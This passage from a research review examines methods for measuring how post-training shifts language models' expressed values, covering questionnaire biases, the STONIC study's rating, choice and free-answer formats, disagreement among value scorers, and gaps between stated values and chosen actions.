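Randomising the order of the options is the most common remedy. According to *GYROval*, it is the only workable one for models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface, since telling a model that the order is random, or asking it to reason first, doesn't remove the bias. But randomising also makes a model that ignores the question look moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns that such a model's answers move towards the centre of the political compass, so a position near the centre mostly means that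 the answers contained little political signal. Researchers should therefore also report how often a model's answer stays the same when the order changes.

Fully randomising the order of the options also scrambles scales that run from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues kept the survey's order in their main analysis. Using only the original order and its reverse keeps the scale intact, but a model that always picks A then splits its answers between the two extremes.

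Another approach is to show the base model example answers. URIAL, a method from Lin and colleagues, puts a system prompt and three example questions with answers before the user's request. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B matched or beat its tuned version on 1,000 varied instructions. However, the example answers are written in the style of a careful assistant and end with safety disclaimers. One is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. If the base model then gives a cautious answer about immigration, it may be copying the examples.

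Lin and colleagues argue that tuning mostly changes style. When they gave the base version of Llama 2 the text that the tuned version had written so far, its most likely next token matched the tuned version's 77.7% of the time. This figure overstates how similar the two models' own answers would be, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's text. The tokens that did change included "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and one such word near the start can determine the answer's stance.

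Plain examples on unrelated topics would bring in fewer values, and giving the tuned model the same examples would keep the comparison fair. But these examples may not be enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight other prompts on the open models, including an interview, a chat and a sample of the answer format, and the results hardly changed.

Instead of asking a model for an answer, researchers can also calculate the probability it gives to prepared replies, as in the method that scores replies with known links to values. This suits base models, which were trained to predict text. Nguyen's coin-flip test has the same advantage and needs only one word. But every prepared reply gets a probability, so coverage is always complete and researchers can't use it to detect that a model ignored the question. Style is also a problem, because GPT-4o wrote the replies for the first method,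 and tuning makes text like GPT-4o's more probable whatever values it expresses. Ranking the replies within each model removes any increase they all share, but benevolence will still rise in the ranking if the benevolent replies sound more like an assistant than the others do.

The strictest option is to drop unusable answers. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) treat unreadable answers as missing, never as neutral, and draw a conclusion about a model only if at least 80% of its answers are valid in each of four sets of situations. This prevents a failure to answer from being counted as a moderate value, but it can leave no base model to compare with the tuned ones. Of the 35 model set-ups they tested, 18 had too few usable answers to check whether ratings predict choices, and all ten that passed this check were tuned models.

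When a base model answers only some of the questions, those questions may not be typical of the full set. For example, the model might give usable answers to 30 of 50 questions about immigration and support immigration in 45% of those answers. The tuned model might answer all 50 and support immigration in 60% of its answers, but in only 50% of its answers to the 30 shared questions. Scoring each model on every question it answered gives a shift of 15 points, while scoring both on the shared questions gives 5 points. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't cover the other 20 questions.

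A last possibility is to measure changes from an instruction-tuned model instead of the base model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* begins every training sequence with instruction tuning, partly to teach the model to reply with an option number. When the opinions in that first stage were balanced, most of the resulting models agreed about equally with both groups, which gave a usable baseline for later stages. However, this comparison leaves out the effect of instruction tuning, which set most of a model's stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

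## Questionnaire items that reveal what they test

Base models often fail to treat a questionnaire item as a question. Tuned models answer it, but the wording usually shows which trait the item measures. For example, the PVQ-40, Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire, has one item describing people who find it very important to help those around them and another describing people who want to be rich and own expensive things. Post-training has made kind, unassuming text more probable, so a tuned model is likely to rate the first description high and the second low, regardless of what it would write when a user asks for advice.

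Psychologists call the tendency to give approved answers social desirability, and in people they usually attribute it to a wish to make a good impression. A model can show the same tendency without such a wish if words like "help" and "rich" make the approved rating more probable. Saying that a model recognises a trait means only that its output depends on such cues.

A model that recognizes what questionnaire items test can answer them consistently. The PVQ-40 has four items for benevolence, which mention helping, loyalty, support and forgiveness, and a model that responds to approved words will rate all four highly. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B averaged 5.62 out of 6 on these items and gave all three power items the same score of 1.5. In a person, this consistency would suggest stable priorities, but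 a model could produce it from the wording alone, in which case the scores would predict little about its behavior elsewhere. One of the everyday requests in the same study is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Consideration for others matters here, but the request contains no words for it, so a learned link between approved words and high ratings doesn't apply.

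### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models of the time a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. The more questions a batch contained, the more socially desirable the answers became. When the batch size increased from one question to 20, GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

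The researchers think the models inferred that someone was assessing them. From five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The best evidence for this explanation is that telling GPT-4 it was taking such a survey, without adding questions, moved its answers to single questions about as far as asking five questions at once did. Still, most of GPT-4's scores on single questions were close to the neutral midpoint of 3, so part of the shift may have come from choosing the neutral option less often once the task was clear. A habit of agreeing explains at most about half of the effect, since reversing the wording of every item reduced it from 0.81 to 0.38 points.

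Newer models are more familiar with these tests. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models which trait each item in four questionnaires measured. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a model's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds, was 0.94 out of 1. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by about two points. The PVQ-40 was one of the two most familiar questionnaires. These results don't prove that models steer their scores when nobody asks them to. A model can also name the trait without having memorised the item, because the wording is usually enough to identify it.

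Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once with instructions to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction moved scores on all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were significant. The researchers then paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and had the models choose the more accurate one. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant.

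The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well than ratings did, though it also collected half as many answers. The models had been told to fake their answers, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary testing. But in a before-and-after study that used matched pairs, a preference for socially approved answers would be much less likely to be mistaken for a change in values.

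A tendency to give socially approved answers can also look like a political leaning. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had models answer a US election survey as simulated voters. Nine of the ten questions had an option that the researchers classed as more socially desirable, and on all nine it was also the more left-leaning one. A model that learns to give approved answers will therefore seem to move left on such a survey, which may explain some of the liberal tilt that researchers find after tuning. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model as the voter, reduced the bias towards desirable answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the other changes in wording had no reliable effect beyond the particular questions tested.

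### Questionnaires against everyday replies

Song and colleagues compared two kinds of value profile in eight tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. One kind came from two questionnaires, the PVQ-40 and a 21-item version of it. The other came from the probabilities the models assigned to Value Portrait's prepared replies to everyday requests.

The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the PVQ-40 and the reply probabilities was only 0.31. In all eight models, the questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the replies (p = 0.004). For personality traits, the corresponding correlations were 0.77 and 0.26. Power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the PVQ-40 in every model. Most other values ranked higher in the replies for some models and lower for others, so no simple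 correction would turn one profile into the other.

The 0.74 is a generous standard, because the shorter questionnaire abridges the longer one and similar sentences should get similar ratings. The average of 0.31 covers a range from −0.08 for Qwen3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B. How the scoring treats length doesn't explain the gap, because scoring per token lowers the agreement further.

The researchers also measured how consistent the answers were within each value, using the share of the variance in item scores that the target value explains:

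$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c (\bar{x}_c - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_c \sum_j (x_{cj} - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here x_cj is the score of item j for value c, n_c is the number of items for that value, x̄_c is their average score and x̄ is the average over all items. If a model rates two benevolence items 6 and 5 and two power items 2 and 1, the target value explains 94% of the variance. If it rates the benevolence items 6 and 1 and the power items 5 and 2, the target value explains none.

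On the PVQ-40, the target value explained 0.526 of the variance on average, compared with 0.231 with random labels. It explained no more of the variance in the reply probabilities than expected by chance. The labels on the replies are still somewhat informative, because when people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, the target value explained 0.084 of the variance, against a chance level of 0.023.

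The contrast between people and models is less damaging than it looks, because the log probability of a reply depends heavily on its length and on how predictable its subject is, neither of which has much to do with values. This variation could hide a modest disposition. Dividing by length didn't reveal any structure, but it doesn't remove the variation due to how predictable the subject is.

The same models could usually identify what a questionnaire item measured, with an average F1 of 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.83 for the BFI-44, a 44-item personality test. For the everyday requests and replies, the average was 0.09. The comparison is a little uneven because the prompt for everyday items asked whether they "primarily" measured a trait, a stricter question, and because many of the correct labels depend on correlations in human ratings that no reader could see in the text.

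### Hiding the target

If a model answers consistently because it recognises what the items test, hiding what they test should make its answers less consistent. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI-44, replacing trait words with concrete behaviour. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when everyone else has run out of things to say.

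| | PVQ-40 | BFI-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Models' recognition of the target (F1) | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.68 |
| Variance explained by the target | 0.526 → 0.432 | 0.492 → 0.241 |
| Models in which it fell | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Correlation with reply probabilities | 0.31 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.46 |

Consistency fell by half on the personality test when the items were reworded. It fell less on the values questionnaire, and that drop could be chance (p = 0.078), but the rewording there had also hidden less of what the items test. For example, a reworded item about a person whose bank balance must keep growing every year still fairly obviously describes someone who cares about wealth. The reworded questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the reply probabilities, as we would expect if the obvious wording had added something to the answers that everyday replies lack.

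The new items, however, differ from the originals in more than their cues. One item, meant to measure self-direction, describes fixing a leaking pipe with the help of a video instead of calling a brother-in-law. A language model never faces that choice, and its ratings of such specific situations might vary even if it had a stable preference for independence. Song and colleagues checked the rewriting with language models and a measure of textual similarity. Having people fill in both versions would show whether the new items still measure the same values.

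### Scale bias as a rival explanation

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain consistent answers by a preference for one end of the scale, whatever the item says. They gave 56 tuned models tests with items worded in opposite directions and split each model's answers into two parts:

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{f - r}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{f + r}{2} - m$$

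Here f and r are the average ratings of the directly worded and reversed items, and m is the midpoint of the scale. A model with f = 4.5 and r = 3.5 on a five-point scale has a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of +1.0. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models on five personality traits, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Across 29 tests, the models' answers looked most consistent where few items were reversed, and this consistency almost vanished where the two wordings were balanced.

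Meyer and colleagues argue that this bias is not social desirability. A model that gave socially approved answers would agree with directly worded items about kindness and disagree with the reversed ones, which would change its trait score but not its bias. They also doubt that the bias is a general habit of agreeing, because some models lean towards high ratings and others towards low ones. Tuned models may still all give approved answers, for example by describing themselves as equally agreeable. The bias explains why models differ from one another, and a tendency they all shared equally would not add to those differences.

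A bias toward high ratings can't explain the PVQ-40 result either, since adding a point to every rating leaves η² unchanged. But it could affect the raw scores for single values. The PVQ-40 has no reversed items, so a model that came to prefer high ratings during training would appear to have become more benevolent.

### The same items before and after tuning

The study by Meyer and colleagues includes no base models, so it can't show what tuning does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their tuned versions. In their self-reports, the tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less between repeated runs for five of the six traits tested.

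Song and colleagues gave identical plain prompts to both versions in each of their four model pairs, two from Qwen and two from Gemma. The rises already mentioned in benevolence, universalism and agreeableness (11 of 12 comparisons, 0.88 points on average) were very uneven. Benevolence rose by only 0.003 points in Qwen2.5 7B, while Gemma 3 4B gained 2.22 points on benevolence and 2.14 on universalism. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average rise is 0.60 points.

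In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the target value explained only 0.194 of the variance in answers, less than the 0.231 expected by chance, so the ratings apparently depended little on the items' content. A model whose ratings don't depend on content scores near the middle of the scale once the researchers average over both option orders. Much of the rise in Gemma 3 4B may therefore have come from the model starting to respond to what the items were about.

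The more informative test combined tuning with the reworded items. The table shows the share of the variance in PVQ-40 scores that the target value explained.

| Model | Original items, base → tuned | Reworded items, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .485 → .642 | .476 → .367 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .194 → .523 | .457 → .546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .490 → .748 | .463 → .449 |
| Qwen3 30B | .499 → .540 | .417 → .425 |
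| Average | .417 → .613 | .453 → .447 |

With the original wording, tuning tied the ratings more closely to the target value in all four pairs, but with the reworded items the average hardly changed. If tuning had given the models firmer values, their answers should have become more consistent under both wordings. The result fits a simpler explanation, that tuning strengthens the response to recognisable words. It holds without the doubtful Gemma 3 4B, since the other three pairs gain 0.15 on the original items and lose 0.04 on the reworded ones.

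The gain was smaller for the reworded items in all four pairs, but the one-sided p-value is .0625, the lowest a sign test on four pairs can give. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in this direction 1 time in 16. A fifth pair with the same result would have lowered the p-value to .031.

A more serious weakness is that the personality test, the BFI-44, doesn't show the pattern. Tuning made answers to its original items more consistent in two pairs and less consistent in the other two. Rewording reduced consistency clearly on the BFI-44 and less clearly on the PVQ-40, but the combined effect of tuning and wording appears only on the PVQ-40.

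### Two changes that don't match

Tuning also changed the probabilities of the prepared replies. Song and colleagues compared this change with the change on the questionnaire. They standardised each profile of ten values, subtracted the base model's profile from the tuned model's, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two changes.

Tuning changed the reply probabilities in similar ways across the four model pairs. The six cosines comparing these changes ranged from .61 to .97 and averaged .78. But within each pair, the values that rose on the questionnaire were no more likely than others to rise in the replies. The four cosines between questionnaire and reply changes ranged from −.30 to +.14 and averaged −.10. The average correlation between the two value rankings was .32 in the base models and .34 in the tuned ones, so tuning didn't make the questionnaire a better guide to the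 replies.

This is the study's most important result for measuring value shifts, because it means we can't generally assume that a questionnaire captures the right change with some added noise. It is less clear what else the result shows. Two unrelated changes across ten values would typically have a cosine of around 0.3 or −0.3, so the four figures are what we would expect if there were no connection. But noise could be hiding a real connection. In three of the four pairs, the questionnaire's rankings of values before and after correlated at .85 or more, which leaves only a small change to compare. The fourth pair is Gemma 3 4B, whose base profile is unreliable.

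The agreement of .78 also needs caution because every model scored the same GPT-4o replies. If tuning favours the style of some of them, the changes will look alike even if no model's values moved. A second bank of replies from a different writer would be a good test, since a change in values should reappear and an effect of style probably would not. The models also never write anything themselves, so the method can't show how often they would produce such replies unprompted.

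Four pairs from two developers are a small sample for a general claim about tuning. The study gives good reason not to assume that a shift in questionnaire answers means a shift in everyday replies, but it doesn't show that the reply probabilities are the true measure of a model's values.

### A change in self-description

A defender of questionnaires can reply that the shift is real whatever causes it, because most of these models describe themselves as kinder after tuning, and self-description is also behaviour. People do ask chatbots about their values, and they usually name the trait when they ask, as a questionnaire does. Okada and colleagues interpret scores this way, as tendencies to respond under standard prompts and not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions.

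That reply is sound as long as nobody uses the self-description to predict something else. *The Personality Illusion* tested such predictions in 12 tuned models, with tasks that included a card game about risk and a set of moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's answer. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for Qwen3 235B was 82%, so self-reports may be more informative in some large models. A model's self-report could also predict its behaviour in ways that research on people would not suggest.

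Instructions produce a similar difference between the questionnaire and the prepared replies. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as a person aged 20 to 39, the shift in the models' PVQ-40 profiles closely matched how real survey respondents of that age differ from others, with a cosine of .95. The cosine for the prepared replies was −.26. Across eight such descriptions, the cosine averaged .60 for the questionnaire and −.03 for the replies. The models could reproduce how a group describes its values without becoming more likely to give the replies that people with those values identify with.

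Researchers can also start from a change they have produced deliberately. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) did this for three pairs of beliefs, then gave the models established scales for qualities such as self-esteem and loneliness. When the researchers measured the probability the model gave each rating, the scale that matched the belief changed most for none of the three pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and for one in Qwen3 8B. With another likelihood-based readout, which they added afterwards, the matching scale changed most for two of the three pairs in both models. A questionnaire can therefore show that training changed something but indicate the wrong trait, so a higher benevolence score after tuning is weak evidence that benevolence in particular changed.

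## Whether ratings, choices and free answers show the same values

A questionnaire and a set of everyday replies differ in both subject matter and answer format, and either difference could explain why they rank a model's values differently. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the situations the same and changing only the answer format. Chetvergov and colleagues did this in STONIC, published in August 2026.

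### The same situations in three formats

STONIC uses 5,144 situations from four existing banks. AIRiskDilemmas supplies 3,000 about AI systems, DailyDilemmas 1,360 about everyday decisions and MoralChoice 680 short moral problems, all with two prepared responses each. The other 104 are the requests from Value Portrait, with five responses each. The researchers gave them to 35 model configurations, 20 tuned and 15 base. (A configuration is a model together with its prompt format and settings.)

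In the rating format, the model sees one response at a time and picks one of six phrases to describe how similar the response is to its own thoughts. In the choice format, it picks between two responses, then sees them again in reverse order. In the free-answer format, it writes a short answer without seeing any prepared responses. A scorer estimates how strongly each text supports or opposes each of the ten Schwartz values. The value profile comes from the scores of the prepared responses the model favoured in the rating and choice formats, and from the scores of its own text in the free-answer format.

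One situation, about a possible divorce, shows how far the formats can diverge. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to a response recommending personal growth and a support network. In the choice format, it preferred a different response to each of the four alternatives, regardless of the order in which the pair appeared. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

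A single situation is weak evidence, but GLM's overall value profiles also differ. Stimulation and benevolence rank highest in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers. Part of this difference may come from missing data, because GLM gave valid answers to only 53% of the choice questions.

### Do models choose what they rate highly?

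For each pair of responses, Chetvergov and colleagues gave a model 1 point if it chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Choosing at random would average 0.5. They could calculate this average for 17 configurations, ten of which met every criterion for a supported result. All ten were tuned, and their median average was 0.73.

All 17 scored above 0.5 in each of the four banks, and all 17 overall results were statistically significant. The count of ten leaves out seven because they fell short of the study's 80% coverage requirement, not because ratings failed to predict choices.

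The 0.73 probably understates the agreement, since a tie counts for at most half a point. If 30% of the pairs had tied ratings, for example, the model would have chosen the higher-rated response in 83% of the rest. The two Qwen3.6 models scored highest, at 0.86 and 0.84, while the other eight scored between 0.67 and 0.76.

The researchers also had models choose between their own free answer and each prepared response. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answer, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This large, consistent preference is weak evidence about values, because a model may assign higher probability to text in its own style or favour a developed answer over a one-line alternative. Models often preferred their own answer even when its value profile differed from that of their earlier choices.

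### Agreement between whole profiles

The median rank correlation between a model's value profiles was .73 for ratings and choices, .43 for ratings and free answers, and .50 for choices and free answers. It was only .04 for the PVQ-40 questionnaire and free answers, but the questionnaire doesn't use the same situations.

The .73 is partly built into the method. Suppose a situation has two responses with value scores v₁ and v₂, and the model rates them r₁ and r₂. After centring the ratings, the rating profile for that situation is

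$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{2} \, (v_1 - v_2)$$

and the choice profile is v₁ − v₂ or v₂ − v₁, depending on which response the model chose. Unless the ratings are tied, the two profiles point in exactly the same direction or in exactly opposite ones. They also share any mistakes the scorer made about the two responses. Free answers are new text with new scoring errors, so their correlations would be lower even if the model's priorities were the same in every format.

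The table shows where six of the ten values ranked on average. The sets of models differ between columns because of missing answers.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

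Conformity ranks near the bottom on the questionnaire but near the top on every other measure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found the opposite in their ten newer models, which scored lower on conformity in concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire. Both studies found that universalism was also lower in conflicts, by 0.53 points in those ten models. The studies used different conflicts and different scorers, and either difference could explain why they disagree about conformity. A correction for answer format that works in one study may therefore make another study's results less accurate.

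### What is missing for base models

Thirteen of the 15 base configurations gave no valid ratings. The table shows the percentage of valid answers for some of the matched pairs.

| Model | Ratings, base → tuned | Choices, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.5 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 33 → 97 | 54 → 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
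| Mistral Nemo | 0 → 5 | 0 → 100 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 |

All four Qwen base models answered essentially every choice question but almost no rating questions, so whether a base model can answer depends on the format. A rating counted only if the reply was one of the six phrases and nothing else, so a model that wrote "like me" and then added another sentence would have counted as giving no rating. Tuned models also failed some formats (last two rows).

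Chetvergov and colleagues planned five comparisons between base and tuned versions, using 13 model families. Two of these, whether ratings predict choices and whether ratings match free answers, had no family with enough data from both versions. The comparison of how much models prefer their own answers had three such families, all from Qwen2.5. The other two had 12 or more, but neither measured a change in values. One concerned coverage, and the other how well a classifier that predicts value scores from a model's internal activity transfers between banks. Both had an adjusted p-value of .0781, the smallest of the set, so no comparison was significant after correction.

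"Not significant" means little for the coverage result. Coverage rose by at least 33 percentage points in all 13 families but still missed the significance threshold. The adjusted p-value of .0781 is 1/64 multiplied by five, the number of planned comparisons. A sign test on 13 independent families that all moved in the same direction would give 2/8,192 before correction, so the researchers' test presumably grouped related families together. Correcting only for the three comparisons with data would have given .047. The researchers were right not to change the correction afterwards, but whether an effect this obvious counts as significant should not depend on that choice.

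The study can't show whether tuning creates, destroys or preserves the link between ratings and choices in any model family, because the base models supplied too few ratings for a comparison. Chetvergov and colleagues draw no causal conclusion about tuning and values.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values expressed in short and long answers by base and tuned versions of five models with up to nine billion parameters. The short answers were decisions on everyday dilemmas, which the base models gave after seeing three worked examples. For the long answers, they told the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for their preferred values first. The value preferences in short and long answers correlated only weakly, and tuning modestly improved the correlation. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either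 did with answers containing five.

The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that tuned models have more consistent values. The method infers preferences from the order of the arguments, so tuning could raise the correlation just by teaching the model to follow the instruction about order.

### Five scorers, one set of answers

Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free answers in five ways. ValueLlama, their main scorer, classifies whether statements extracted from the answer support or oppose a value. DeBERTa, a smaller classifier that they applied in three ways, detects only whether a value is present. FULCRA scores the complete answer on all ten values.

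| Scorer | Any non-zero score | Highest score at least 0.5 | Several values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 53.1% | 50.9% | 26.4% |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 96.3% | 23.2% | 0.3% |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97.1% | 29.9% | 1.1% |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | 62.9% | 12.6% |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.7% |

ValueLlama detected no value in almost half of the answers, while FULCRA detected several in nearly all of them. FULCRA's top two values were usually almost tied, so which one ranked first means little. Universalism ranked second to last when ValueLlama scored the extracted statements, but first when DeBERTa scored the same statements. These two scorers' rankings of a model's values had a median correlation of .39, slightly lower than the .43 between ratings and free answers. Changing the scorer could therefore alter a model's value profile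 about as much as switching from ratings to free answers.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. An answer that warns against seeking power mentions power but opposes it, so a scorer that detects whether a value is present should score it differently from one that measures support for the value. Other disagreements depend on interpretation, such as whether a fear of arrest expresses conformity or security.

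Three human annotators also disagreed about which values were present in 200 free answers. Their agreement had a kappa of .415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed on 74% of the labels, compared with about 55% expected by chance. The researchers took the majority label as a reference and calculated how often each scorer would rank a present value above an absent one. The figure was 89% for FULCRA on the 91 answers available for it, and 78% for DeBERTa on all 200. For ValueLlama it was 59%, barely better than guessing. Detecting whether a value is present isn't ValueLlama's main purpose, but the low figure is a reason to distrust profiles that depend on ValueLlama, including the ones behind the .43 and .50.

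ValueLlama's scores also provide the study's only broad comparison of values before and after tuning, because 14 of the 15 base models wrote something for nearly every situation. No value's median change exceeded 0.025, whereas benevolence and universalism differed by 0.11 in the average profile. Benevolence rose in only four of the 13 families, although it usually rises on questionnaires. This is weak evidence that tuning changed little, because any non-empty text counted as an answer and the human check included only tuned models.

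### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's stated values may also differ from the actions it recommends or selects. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. The models then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. For example, one action for social power in health was deciding which provider the whole family visits.

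The researchers describe the gap as substantial, with alignment scores from .179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .564 for GPT-4o mini. Yet the two answers disagreed in only 14% to 19% of cases. Both descriptions are correct, because the alignment score is an F1 score that leaves out every case where the model accepted the value both times:

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

Here b is the number of cases where the model rejected the value in both tasks, and m is the number of mismatches. With 15 mismatches in 100 cases, F1 is .40 if b is 5 and .73 if b is 20. Models accepted most of the values, which kept b small. A model that rejected a random quarter of the values in each task would have mismatches in 37.5% of cases, so most of these models were far more consistent than chance.

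In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value when asked about it and then chose the action that expressed that value, so it may have favoured such actions regardless of the value. Claude Sonnet 4 more often accepted a value and then chose the action against it. Some mismatches could also come from errors in the prepared actions, since annotators judged only 88% of a sample to be correct.

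These "actions" are still answers to a multiple-choice question. So are the "revealed" preferences in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares answers to abstract questions about which of two values matters more with choices in AIRiskDilemmas. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, came closer to ordinary use. They asked four models which Schwartz values their advice to a user should encourage or discourage, then had them write the advice. On 500 scenarios, the match between the stated values and the advice had an F1 score of .44 to .48, compared with about .30 for random labels. When the models reasoned first, the score fell for three of them and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

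Much of this gap may come from what a short reply leaves out. If a model's stated profile encourages six values but its advice mentions only three, the other three count as neutral and therefore as mismatches. GPT-4o's stated and expressed profiles differed on average by the equivalent of about one value in three being a single step off, such as "neutral" instead of "encourage". The scorer also adds errors, since its agreement with human labels was about .62 (kappa). Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why power and achievement appear in GPT-4o's reasoning but often not in its advice. However, they tested no base models, so this is a guess.

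### From tests to real conversations

Evidence from real use is still separate from evidence from tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* analysed 309,815 conversations with three Claude models. The researchers grouped the values Huang and colleagues found into 339 broader ones, had Claude mark which of these each conversation expressed, and summarised the results on four axes, such as warmth against rigour. They checked the resulting profiles against the impressions of users and staff, for example that Sonnet 4.6 is warm, and found a match. They didn't give the models a value test for comparison.

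The differences between models were small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet conversation about 61% of the time. The four axes together captured 15% of the variation that remained after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, belongs to the model family under study.

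Comparing such data with test scores would not be simple. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, so an English test could be accurate for English and still disagree with worldwide use. The interface also matters, since *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that identical prompts gave different results through developer access and through the public chatbots, on benchmarks that included social bias and sycophancy. Real conversations can show differences between released assistants, but they provide no baseline from before tuning because the public rarely talks to base models.

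### Separate profiles or a combined one

Combining the formats has a real statistical advantage. If ratings, choices and free answers all partly reflect the same priorities, averaging them reduces the errors peculiar to each. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k measures with a mean correlation of r̄ is

$$\frac{k \bar{r}}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{r}}$$

STONIC's three correlations average .55, which gives a result of .79. That would be respectable for a questionnaire, but it is too high here because ratings and choices share the same scored texts. Zheng and colleagues also make a conceptual argument for an overall picture, which is that two models can give similar answers to individual questions and still organise their priorities differently. But they get that picture from a single format, their forced ranking, so their argument doesn't require mixing formats. They also found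 that a good overall match with people can hide poor matches on particular groups of values.

Chetvergov and colleagues prefer to keep the formats separate, because an average would hide which task produced each part of GLM's profile. They also calculate a combined consistency score, but label it exploratory. Eighteen configurations have no combined score, and gaps in the value scores lower the consistency scores of the rest. The ranking hardly changes when they switch scorers, but this doesn't validate the scorers, since every version of the combined score includes the same agreement between ratings and choices.

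Missing answers are the stronger reason to keep formats separate when measuring a value shift. Suppose a model would score 0.2 for self-direction in free answers and 0.8 in choices, both before and after tuning. If the base model gives no valid choices, averaging the available scores gives 0.2 for the base model and 0.5 for the tuned model. The average rises by 0.3 only because the tuned model answers in one more format.

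Researchers can avoid this by calculating the shift within each format first, then averaging only over formats that both versions answered. In STONIC, most families would then have only free answers to compare, and only the three Qwen2.5 pairs would also have nearly complete choices.
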